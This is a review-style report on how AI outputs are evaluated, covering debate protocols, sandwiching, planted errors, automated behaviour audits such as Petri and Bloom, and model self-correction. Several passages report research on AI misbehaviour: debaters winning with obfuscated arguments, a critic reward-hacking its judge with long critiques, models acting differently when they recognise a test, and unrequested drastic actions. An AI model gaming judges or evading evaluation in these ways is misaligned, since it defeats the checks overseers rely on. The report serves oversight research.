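Giving every reviewer the same critique can also make their verdicts less independent. In a test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a machine-learning paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four raters are too few to establish an effect, but the worry is reasonable because everyone who reads the critique may miss a fault it leaves out. Having some reviewers work without the critique would help find such faults.

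If a critique is too hard to judge, a model can write a critique of the critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 annotators and 64 hard school mathematics questions. The annotators answered 44% correctly alone, 69% after reading two solutions by the model Qwen2.5-72B, 70% after also reading its critiques of those solutions, and 66% after a further round of critiques. The model's own solutions were right 63% of the time. One question is worth 1.6 percentage points, so the differences between the assisted scores could easily be due to chance. The help didn't save much time, as each question still took more than 20 minutes.

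### Sandwiching

It is hard to test whether AI help works on questions that nobody can answer. Researchers therefore use *sandwiching*, with questions that experts can answer but the participants can't. The name refers to a model whose ability lies between that of the participants and that of the experts. A basic test has three steps:

1. Non-experts answer the questions alone.
2. They answer again with the model's help, without seeing the experts' answers.
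3. The researchers score both sets of answers against the experts' answers.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision as the measure of a method's success. It is just as important to compare the assisted non-experts with the model alone, because if they do no better, they might as well have accepted the model's answers.

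In an early sandwiching test by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who talked with a model beat both the model and unaided people on two sets of questions. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia's team suspects that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy can beat both the model and unaided people, but it stops working once the model can answer every question the participants can.

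Recchia and colleagues then chose questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, that participants were unlikely to know about. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions before and after talking with GPT-3.5. The model's direct answer was right for three of the four. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's direct answer.

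Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They scored 73%, against 69% for the other half, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did clearly better on the questions that the model got wrong, where human judgement is most needed.

More time and access to the web didn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and researched each one online for about 20 minutes. Half also received the model's suggestions for what to look up. Freelancers with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Confidence in the wrong answers also rose among those who had been offered $15 for every correct answer.

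Ten people who worked without AI also scored 73% overall. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. A group of ten is too small to show that the AI's answers did harm, but these scores suggest that evaluators may gain as much from finding the best reviewers as from giving average ones an AI assistant.

### Judging a debate between models

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable models defend opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend, so that a judge who couldn't find an error alone can recognise it when the other model points it out.

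Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. In the basic version:

1. A participant reads two statements, picks the one that seems true and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.
2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defend one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words. Both write at the same time, so neither can reply to the other within a turn.
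3. The participant reads the debate, chooses again and gives a new confidence.

Other participants talked with a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, which was the false one about half the time. By design, about half of all participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People with a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
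| People with a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people with a debate, voting weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The people who read a debate improved significantly, but they started with lower accuracy than the people with a single adviser. Judging by the percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so the 9-point difference in their final accuracy could be chance. A score of 57.6% is also not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

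The two AI judges in the table already knew most of the answers. An evaluator who trusted GPT-5.2 would have got far better answers by asking it directly than by having a person judge a debate. Debate is meant for questions that no trustworthy model can answer, and this experiment only imitates that situation.

The debate clearly helped GPT-5.2, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. Most of the other AI judges Carro and colleagues tested didn't clearly improve, and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. So results from human judges don't apply to a cheap AI judge.

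Combining several people's verdicts helped more than having them talk. Groups that voted after reading a debate did best, but discussing it afterwards left individual accuracy at about 62%. More confident judgements were also more often right. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61% of people's judgements after a debate were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85, which were 28% of the total. An evaluator could accept these high-confidence verdicts and escalate the rest to an expert.

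Earlier, mixed results help to explain these. Carro and colleagues recount that debate beat a single adviser in 2023 and 2024 experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without such a text, debate didn't consistently beat a judge who simply answered the question. This suggests that debate helps most when the debaters can give the judge facts to use. Similarly, Jain and colleagues' raters gained from quotations, but did no better than without help when shown two opposing AI arguments about a sentence.

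### When an error is too well hidden to find

AISI describes human experiments at OpenAI in 2020 in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or *obfuscated arguments*, whose flaws are very hard to find.

Suppose a debater makes a 200-step argument with one false step. If its opponent can identify the false step, the judge needs to check only that one. But the opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument fails. A judge who has time to check ten steps at random then has a 5% chance of finding the error. Rejecting every long argument wouldn't work either, because some true conclusions require long arguments.

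Two changes to the rules might help. *Cross-examination* lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent, which makes it harder for the opponent to change the meaning of an ambiguous claim later. In *prover-estimator debate*, one model divides a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so the estimator doesn't have to pinpoint the error. Theoretical work describes conditions under which this avoids the problem, but AISI lists it among the protocols that still need to be tested with people.

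Short debates can't show how serious the problem is. The debates in Carro's experiments had at most 600 words, which leaves little room for hiding an error. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to argue against mathematical solutions. Without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won almost every time, because the AI judge favoured long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues warn that a short critique may leave out an explanation the judge needs.

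Debate also becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between the judge and the debaters grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but success declined in every game as the supervised system became stronger. There is little evidence from everyday use, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

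### Reducing review in stages: Utah's acne pilot

Some organisations want to reduce human review once an AI system has proved itself. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue first prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

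These stages depend on the number of patients, which is a weak measure of safety. If a physician finds no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, it could be as high as 0.6%, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000. These limits assume that the physician catches every error, and they double if physicians catch only half. The evidence on over-trust suggests that physicians who see the AI's choice first will miss some.

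The evidence for ending the first stage should therefore include how many of the AI's errors the physicians catch. The company could have a second physician choose a treatment for a random share of patients without seeing the AI's choice. It could also mix in invented cases with known mistakes, such as a treatment unsafe during pregnancy, much as OpenAI's programmers planted bugs. The AI would move to the second stage only if the upper limit on its serious error rate, corrected for missed errors, was below a figure agreed in advance. That figure can be higher for acne creams than for drugs that can kill.

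The decision to end the second stage should also depend on how the patients fared. Skin treatments can take weeks to work, and a side effect may appear after the physician has reviewed the decision. If 400 patients signed up within two weeks, the pilot could reach its third stage before anyone knew most of their outcomes.

In the third stage, the size of the weekly sample determines which problems the physician can notice. If 2% of prescriptions were wrong, a physician who checked 20 a week would have only a one-in-three chance of finding an error in any given week, while one who checked 100 would have an 87% chance. The sample should include confident decisions as well as uncertain ones. Full review should resume if the model changes, a new treatment is introduced or errors exceed the agreed limit.

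It is best to agree on these conditions before the pilot starts. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and requires Nolla to follow a safety protocol that can change only if all parties, including Nolla, sign. It also allows Nolla to share de-identified patient data with outside auditors vetted by the state, so someone other than Nolla could estimate the error rates.

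Utah has already had a dispute over an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The pilot began in January 2026, and in April the state's Medical Licensing Board urged the AI office to suspend it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. An error limit set in advance would give both sides a result to check, though it wouldn't settle every such dispute.

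## What can synthetic data add to evaluation?

*Synthetic data* means test items, outputs or labels that come from a model instead of people. The invented prescriptions for testing Utah's physicians would be synthetic data if a model wrote them. Evaluators use such data in three ways, each of which still needs people.

| Use | Pipeline | Where people are still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Describe what to test → a model writes the items → remove broken or repetitive ones → run the models → score the results | Writing the description, reading sample items, labelling some of the results |
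| Outputs with known faults | Take a correct output → insert one fault and record it → check the fault → give the judge both versions | Confirming that the original is correct and the fault matters, collecting natural faults for comparison |
| Preference data for training a judge | Take an instruction → write a good answer and a worse one → sample verdicts → keep those that pick the good answer → train | Writing the instructions, testing the trained judge against human labels |

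All three save experts' time. Inserting faults can also help when a task is too hard for the experts, because whoever inserts a false step in a long proof knows where it is, even if no reader could find it.

### Measuring a catch rate with planted errors

Suppose an evaluator plants one error in each of 100 correct outputs, and a judge catches 80. Allowing for sampling error, the judge's catch rate for errors of this kind is probably between 71% and 87%. That range doesn't apply to natural errors, which may be subtler. If the judge then flags 40 of 1,000 new outputs, with no false alarms, an 80% catch rate implies that 50 are bad, but if the judge catches only 40% of natural errors, 100 are bad.

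A judge that flagged everything would catch every planted error, so the evaluator also has to measure false alarms. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, did this by comparing each faulty output with the correct original. The outputs were records of AI agents looking up laboratory results and ordering treatment in a test medical records system. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 copies with one error each, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped blood test. Six AI judges read the runs separately. Each judge's score, Δ, is the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of correct originals it flagged.

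| What the judges received | Δ when the error left the final answer unchanged | Δ when it changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the data the system returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |

Judges that received only the final answer flagged about half of the faulty runs, but they flagged correct runs just as often. Without the correct twins for comparison, an evaluator might have concluded that these judges could detect about half of the faulty runs.

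Planting errors also provides enough examples of each kind to find a grader's specific weaknesses. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory test. Adding the agent's reasoning to the judges' prompt made the judges worse at detecting wrongly reported values. Together, the judges and a rule-based checker caught 97% of the planted errors, but this probably overstates how well they would do in a hospital, because the checker's rules cover patient identity, doses and required tests, which are among the things Ghafouri altered.

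Planted errors need to be checked, because an edit may be harmless. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) uses programmatic checks, clinicians' review and an AI judge that decides whether each planted medical error could plausibly change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

### Are natural errors harder to catch?

Planted bugs are usually easier to find than natural ones, but the size of the gap varies widely. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compares the two cleanly because both kinds were in the same 42 chip designs. Twelve reviewer models missed 1.8% of the planted bugs and 5.6% of the bugs that a model had introduced while writing the design. A planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that it generated to look right. In both conditions, the reviewers' main weakness was rejecting correct designs, which they did about 22% of the time.

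The gap between planted and natural errors was wider in a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers it scores as unreliable. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. The system withheld between 70% and 100% of each kind, but only 43.7% of its model's natural wrong answers. It also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers, so it barely distinguished them from the natural wrong ones. The system had checks built to catch each kind of planted error, which probably explains much of the gap. An AI judge labelled most of the natural answers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

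The largest gap comes from *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a test of automated code review. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of bugs caught with the share of warnings that were right. F1 was 0.847 on a benchmark with planted bugs and 0.066 on real samples alone. Each planted bug was a well-known type, placed alone in its sample and typically confined to five lines. F1 also falls when bugs are rare or the list of known bugs is incomplete, so the subtlety of real bugs may not explain the whole drop.

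Planted errors can be harder to catch than natural ones if people design them to be. When McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, they asked programmers to plant bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were harder for people to find than natural bugs in ChatGPT's code. But a reviewer had already caught every natural bug in that comparison, so those bugs were probably easier to find than average.

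Many collections of natural errors include only the errors that somebody noticed. *RTLReviewBench* largely avoids this problem by using simulations to find bugs, but simulations can be wrong. Before the team audited the simulations, most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator. Much of that apparent miss rate came from faults in the simulations.

### Choosing which errors to plant

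Natural errors may be too rare to rely on alone. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 peer reviews with the papers they reviewed and found false claims in at most 20 of the reviews, about 1.7%. At that rate, they would have to read roughly 5,800 reviews to find 100 that contain false claims. Withdrawn papers are a quicker source of flawed science, but *FLAWS* (2025) points out that they may contain errors besides the stated reason for withdrawal.

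A single catch rate for planted errors can hide large differences between kinds of error. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 60 wrong digits and 60 misstated rules or formulas in engineering solutions. Four AI judges marked at most about a third of the misstated rules as errors. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), judges caught most of the false findings planted in reports, but undercounted missing findings when a report omitted more than one.

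Evaluators should therefore measure the catch rate for each kind of error separately and weight the results by how often each kind occurs naturally. A judge that catches 90% of slips and 30% of conceptual errors has a catch rate of 60% on an even mix. If four in five natural errors are conceptual, its catch rate in use is 42%. To estimate those weights, people must label a sample of natural errors, but that sample can be much smaller than the planted set.

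Some researchers try to make the planted errors more natural. For *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 programmers distinguished synthetic bugs from real ones with 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. But a bug can look real to a programmer and still be easier for a judge to catch. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) learns to create bugs by reversing real fixes, and the resulting tasks were about as difficult as those designed by experts. Similar difficulty is better evidence than appearance, but here it means how hard the bugs are to fix, which may differ from how hard they are to notice.

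Evaluators should report catch rates on both realistic planted errors and natural ones until someone shows that the two rates match. Belikova and Rykov (2026) similarly argue in *Mycelium* that a detector's score reflects both the detector and the benchmark, and can't be assumed to hold in another setting.

### Training a judge on deliberately worse answers

Developers usually train an AI judge on thousands of human preferences. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, replaced these with preferences that they constructed:

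1. Take an instruction written by a user and have a model answer it.
2. Have the model write a closely related instruction and a good answer to that one. This second answer counts as the worse answer to the original instruction.
3. Show the judge both answers in random order and sample 15 verdicts, each with its reasoning.
4. Keep one verdict that picks the intended answer. If there is none, discard the pair.
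5. Train the starting model on the kept verdicts, then use the trained model as the judge in the next round.

If the instruction asked how to store fresh basil, for example, the worse answer might be a good explanation of how to dry it. Nobody has to compare the two answers to label them, because we already know from how they were made which one is worse.

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, started with Llama 3 70B and 20,582 instructions. Over five rounds of training, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%, with about two-thirds of the gain in the first round. Training the same model on an existing set of human preferences gave 85.6%. But agreement with people on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. The small gain may only reflect how poorly MT-Bench separates good judges from excellent ones, or the judge may have mainly learned to notice answers to the wrong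 question, which would help less when both answers are on topic.

Step 4 limits what the judge can learn. Discarding pairs removes some that were mislabelled, such as when the "worse" answer is fine, but it also removes the pairs the judge finds hardest. More rounds can recover some of these hard pairs only if the judge improves enough to pick the intended answer at least once.

The best judge in Kohli's panel, a general-purpose model, has since scored higher than Meta's judge on RewardBench. The newer trained judges in You and colleagues' survey were tested on other benchmarks, so their scores can't be compared directly with Meta's 88.3%. The method could still help keep a small judge up to date, because developers could use constructed preferences to retrain the judge on newer models' answers without collecting new human labels each time.

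### Tests that a model writes and runs

Models can also write whole test scenarios and play the other parts in them. Anthropic has released two such tools for finding troubling behaviour, such as deceiving users or sabotaging a task. One of them, Petri, explores many kinds of behaviour. A person writes a *seed*, which is a short description of a situation. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools while the tested model responds, and a judge model scores the conversation.

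*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one behaviour at a time, in depth. A person describes the behaviour, and models work out what counts as an example of it, write scenarios that might provoke it, run them and score each conversation from 1 to 10. The team used it to build tests of four behaviours and run them on 16 models within a few days.

To check Bloom's scores, its team labelled 40 conversations by hand and compared 11 AI judges with those labels. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and the next best had 0.75. With only 40 conversations, the true correlation for Opus could be anywhere from about 0.72 to 0.93. The team had also refined the judge's prompt by studying mistakes made by these two models. The conversations covered 12 behaviours, with about three conversations for each, which is too few to show whether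 the judge is reliable on any particular behaviour.

Gupta and colleagues also tested Bloom on planted behaviour. They instructed each of ten models to display a particular quirk, hid the instruction from the judge, and compared each model with the same model without the instruction. Bloom separated nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, the quirk was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. As with planted errors, a model's natural faults may be less obvious than a quirk it has been told to display.

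A model may behave better when it recognises a test. To make tests harder to recognise, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used a classifier that made the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and people rewrote the seeds with more concrete detail. With both changes, Claude models remarked less often that they were being tested, with a median reduction of 47.3%. The reduction was 37.2% with the classifier alone and 21.7% with the new seeds alone.

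In the more realistic tests, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. When Anthropic's researchers read the conversations, they concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunities to misbehave because these had become too subtle. An evaluator who saw only the scores could have taken the drop for better behaviour.

*Petri 2.0* ran 181 seeds with two auditors and had three AI judges score every conversation, giving 1,086 scores for each model. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Their absolute level depends on how many seeds could provoke a behaviour, so they don't show how often that behaviour would occur in real use.

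*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic transferred Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026 to make the tool independent of any AI developer. Version 3.0, released alongside the transfer, incorporates Bloom, and an add-on can test a model with the system prompt and surrounding software it has in real use. The UK's AI Security Institute uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

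### Do generated tests favour the model that wrote them?

A model can have an advantage on a test it wrote, and the advantage grows when it also judges the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models write texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated each text into English, and the model that wrote the text ranked the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first, though at most one of them can be the best.

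The table shows how many places higher each model ranked on its own test than on the other two models' tests, averaged over four languages. The second row uses scores from an independent translation metric.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model writes and judges | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Model writes, independent metric scores | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Using an independent scorer removed 83% of Claude's advantage and about half of Gemini's, but only 19% of GPT-4.1's. The remaining advantage comes from the test items. Xu and colleagues think each model relies on its own stock phrases in a language it handles poorly, and then translates those phrases better than other models do.

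They also generated 200 texts and kept the 50 that were least alike. Compared with 50 random texts, this lowered Gemini's advantage from 0.21 to 0.17 places and GPT-4.1's from 0.24 to 0.20, and turned Claude's small advantage into a small disadvantage. They emphasise the larger improvement over the 50 most similar texts, but the random set is closer to what an evaluator would have without filtering.

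Choosing a language the models know well helps more. When the models wrote the texts in English and translated them into Bemba or Aymara, no model's advantage exceeded 0.15 places. The problem also matters less when the models under test are much weaker than the one writing the test. For example, the three leading models all ranked three open models in the same order.

### Easy items and blind spots

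A model that has to supply the answers along with the questions may avoid questions it can't answer. Xu and colleagues found this when they asked models to write each Bemba text together with its translation. Gemini's texts became much easier to translate, with an average error score of 2.73, compared with 8.49 when it wrote only the texts. The difference was small for GPT-4.1 and Claude. Asking only for questions is an easy fix, but someone else then has to provide the ground truth, and the models still favoured themselves.

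Generated tests also miss behaviours that the generator is bad at provoking. Gupta and colleagues had four models run the same Bloom scenarios, including some that tested a model instructed to become steadily more peppy. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the peppy model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one, compared with about six points when other models ran them. An evaluator who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was barely there. Running the scenarios with several models reduces this risk, although models share many blind spots.

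Conventional program-analysis tools can help AI judges catch some of the errors they miss. *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025) planted errors in 100 programs written in COBOL, an old business language, and tested AI judges with and without hints from such a tool. The judges caught about 45% to 63% of the errors without hints, depending on the model, and 48% to 74% with them. The improvement came mostly from kinds of errors they had previously missed.

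These figures cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. People can look for other kinds by reading a random sample of real outputs, and a model can then plant more errors of each new kind they find.

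## Can a model find and fix its own mistakes?

In *self-correction*, a model reviews and revises its own output, sometimes after only a request to check its answer. This is often the cheapest way to get an output reviewed.

Some revision uses outside feedback. When a model tests its code and rewrites a function that fails, the test result gives it information it didn't have before. A web search can do the same for a factual claim. This kind of revision is about as dependable as the test or the search results. In *intrinsic self-correction*, the model has only the question and its own first answer to work from.

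Intrinsic self-correction is a form of evaluation, because the model has to judge its answer before deciding whether to change it. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones will revise both.

### When does revision raise accuracy?

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It then reviews its answers, correcting 20% of the 30 wrong ones and spoiling 10% of the 70 right ones. It gains 6 right answers and loses 7, so its accuracy falls to 69%, even though it was twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

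More generally, let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers the model fixes and s the share of right answers it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)f − as,

so revision helps only if

f/s > a/(1 − a).

A model that is right half the time becomes more accurate by reviewing its answers if it fixes wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. At 70% accuracy, the fix rate must be more than about 2.3 times the spoil rate, at 90% more than 9 times, and at 99% more than 99 times. If the rates stayed the same from one review to the next, repeated reviews would move accuracy towards f/(f + s), where f is the fix rate and s is the spoil rate. This is 67% here, whatever the starting accuracy.

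Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested whether Phi-4-reasoning-plus could correct its own answers to school mathematics questions. The model fixed 27 of its 99 wrong answers but spoiled 31 of its 1,220 right ones, a net loss of four. Its fix rate was nearly 11 times its spoil rate, but it started with more than 12 times as many right answers as wrong ones, so it needed a ratio above 12 to improve its score. It might have done better with a higher length limit, since about half of its first attempts reached the limit.

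### Early tests without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer, and then answer again using the criticism. They repeated the last two steps once.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
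| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-4 answered only 200 questions, so its drop in accuracy over two reviews amounts to 13 fewer correct answers. To break even from its starting accuracy, it would have needed to correct wrong answers at 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones.

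Earlier studies had reported large gains, but some of them used the answer key to stop the model from revising correct answers. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. This rule makes the spoil rate zero, so accuracy on multiple-choice questions can rise even if the model's second answers are blind guesses, since some of those will be right. The rule also requires the answer key, and with the key, the model's review is unnecessary.

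Other gains came from a poor first prompt. In one task, models had to write text containing certain words, and a published method had raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0% through revision. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found such problems throughout the field. No major study they reviewed fairly showed that prompting alone let models improve their own best answers on general tasks. Some studies let the model search the web during the review but not for the first answer, so part of the gain may have come from the search results.

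They also found that models can usually correct a mistake when they get reliable feedback about it, so the hard part is finding the mistake. This is easier when the model can check parts of an answer separately. For example, if a model lists politicians born in New York, it can then check each one's birthplace.

Simpler uses of the same computing power can also be more accurate than revision. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers, which took nine responses per question and reached 83.0% accuracy. Asking the model nine times and taking the most common answer reached 88.2%.

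### Training a model to revise

Developers can also train a model to correct itself. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models to imitate examples of successful corrections, but the models learned to change their answers very little. Rewarding correct final answers didn't solve the problem, because a model could earn the reward by improving its first answer and then leaving it alone.

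*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes SCoRe, a method with two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to what the model would have written before this training, so that there are still mistakes to fix. The second stage rewards correct answers on both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

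| | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from fixing more wrong answers.

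SCoRe also beat simple voting. With 32 solutions per problem, voting among independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting among 16 attempts that the model had each revised once raised it by 10.5. But the training rewards came from answer keys and software tests, so the method still needs ground truth during training, though not during use.

### Mistakes that models miss in their own text

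A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by putting the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. One model corrected a user's claim that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same claim appeared in its own reply, it ended the reply there without correcting it.

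Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy when the mistake is the model's own) / (accuracy when it is the user's).

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. At that average, a model that recovered from 80% of users' mistakes would recover from only 28% of the same mistakes in its own text.

Much of this failure seems to come from training data, which rarely shows a writer noticing a mistake partway through. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training.

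But these were mostly planted mistakes, and natural ones were much harder to catch. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author therefore does little to help models catch most natural mistakes, perhaps because the models lack the knowledge to recognise them.

### How do newer models do?

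*Reasoning models* write out long working before they answer, and they often check it as they go. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched outputs for phrases such as "let me check". These phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Much of the self-correction in newer models therefore happens before they answer.

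Reasoning models rarely change an answer when they check it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) identified every candidate answer that eight reasoning models wrote while working on mathematics problems. Over 90% of the reviews that followed an answer confirmed it, whether it was right or wrong. The reviews took up 17% to 48% of the text and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The study doesn't count mistakes that a model fixes before its first candidate answer, so it understates the value of checking.

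In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explicitly review their answers. The table compares two of their tests. In SAT, the model has to find true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of expert-level questions, here multiple-choice. The figures for fixed and spoiled answers are percentages of all questions.

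| Model | SAT accuracy | Fixed / spoiled | HLE accuracy | Fixed / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 32.5 / 2.1 | 9.5% → 12.5% | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 17.9 / 0.0 | 11.0% → 13.5% | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 14.5 / 0.4 | 13.5% → 20.0% | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 22.6 / 0.4 | 16.5% → 23.5% | 15.5 / 8.5 |
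| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 97.0% → 100% | 3.0 / 0.0 | 34.2% → 35.4% | 10.6 / 9.3 |

A SAT problem can be hard to solve, but checking a solution only requires substituting its values into the formula. On these problems, the models rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one, and all five improved clearly.

The HLE gains are weaker evidence that models can judge their own work. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned more than three-quarters of its right answers (8.5 of 11 percentage points). Its accuracy still rose because it had so few right answers to lose. A model that mostly guesses can improve by guessing again, so a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that it recognised its mistakes. Only the gains of DeepSeek and Flash Lite on HLE were statistically significant.

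Zhang's results for 29 open models are less favourable than Stav's. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. On the reading questions, wording that pressed models harder to change their answers spoiled more answers than it corrected.

Zhang also had a small classifier decide from the first answer whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the classifier raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder on causal reasoning, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and using the classifier eliminated the whole gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory. The classifier also needs labelled training examples.

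Better models don't necessarily gain more from reviewing their own work, because they have fewer mistakes to fix and those may be harder to find. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model fixed their own mistakes 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. Lu and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers as correct. These studies don't include the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact rates may have changed, but the break-even condition becomes harder to meet as first answers improve.

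### Is judging easier than producing?

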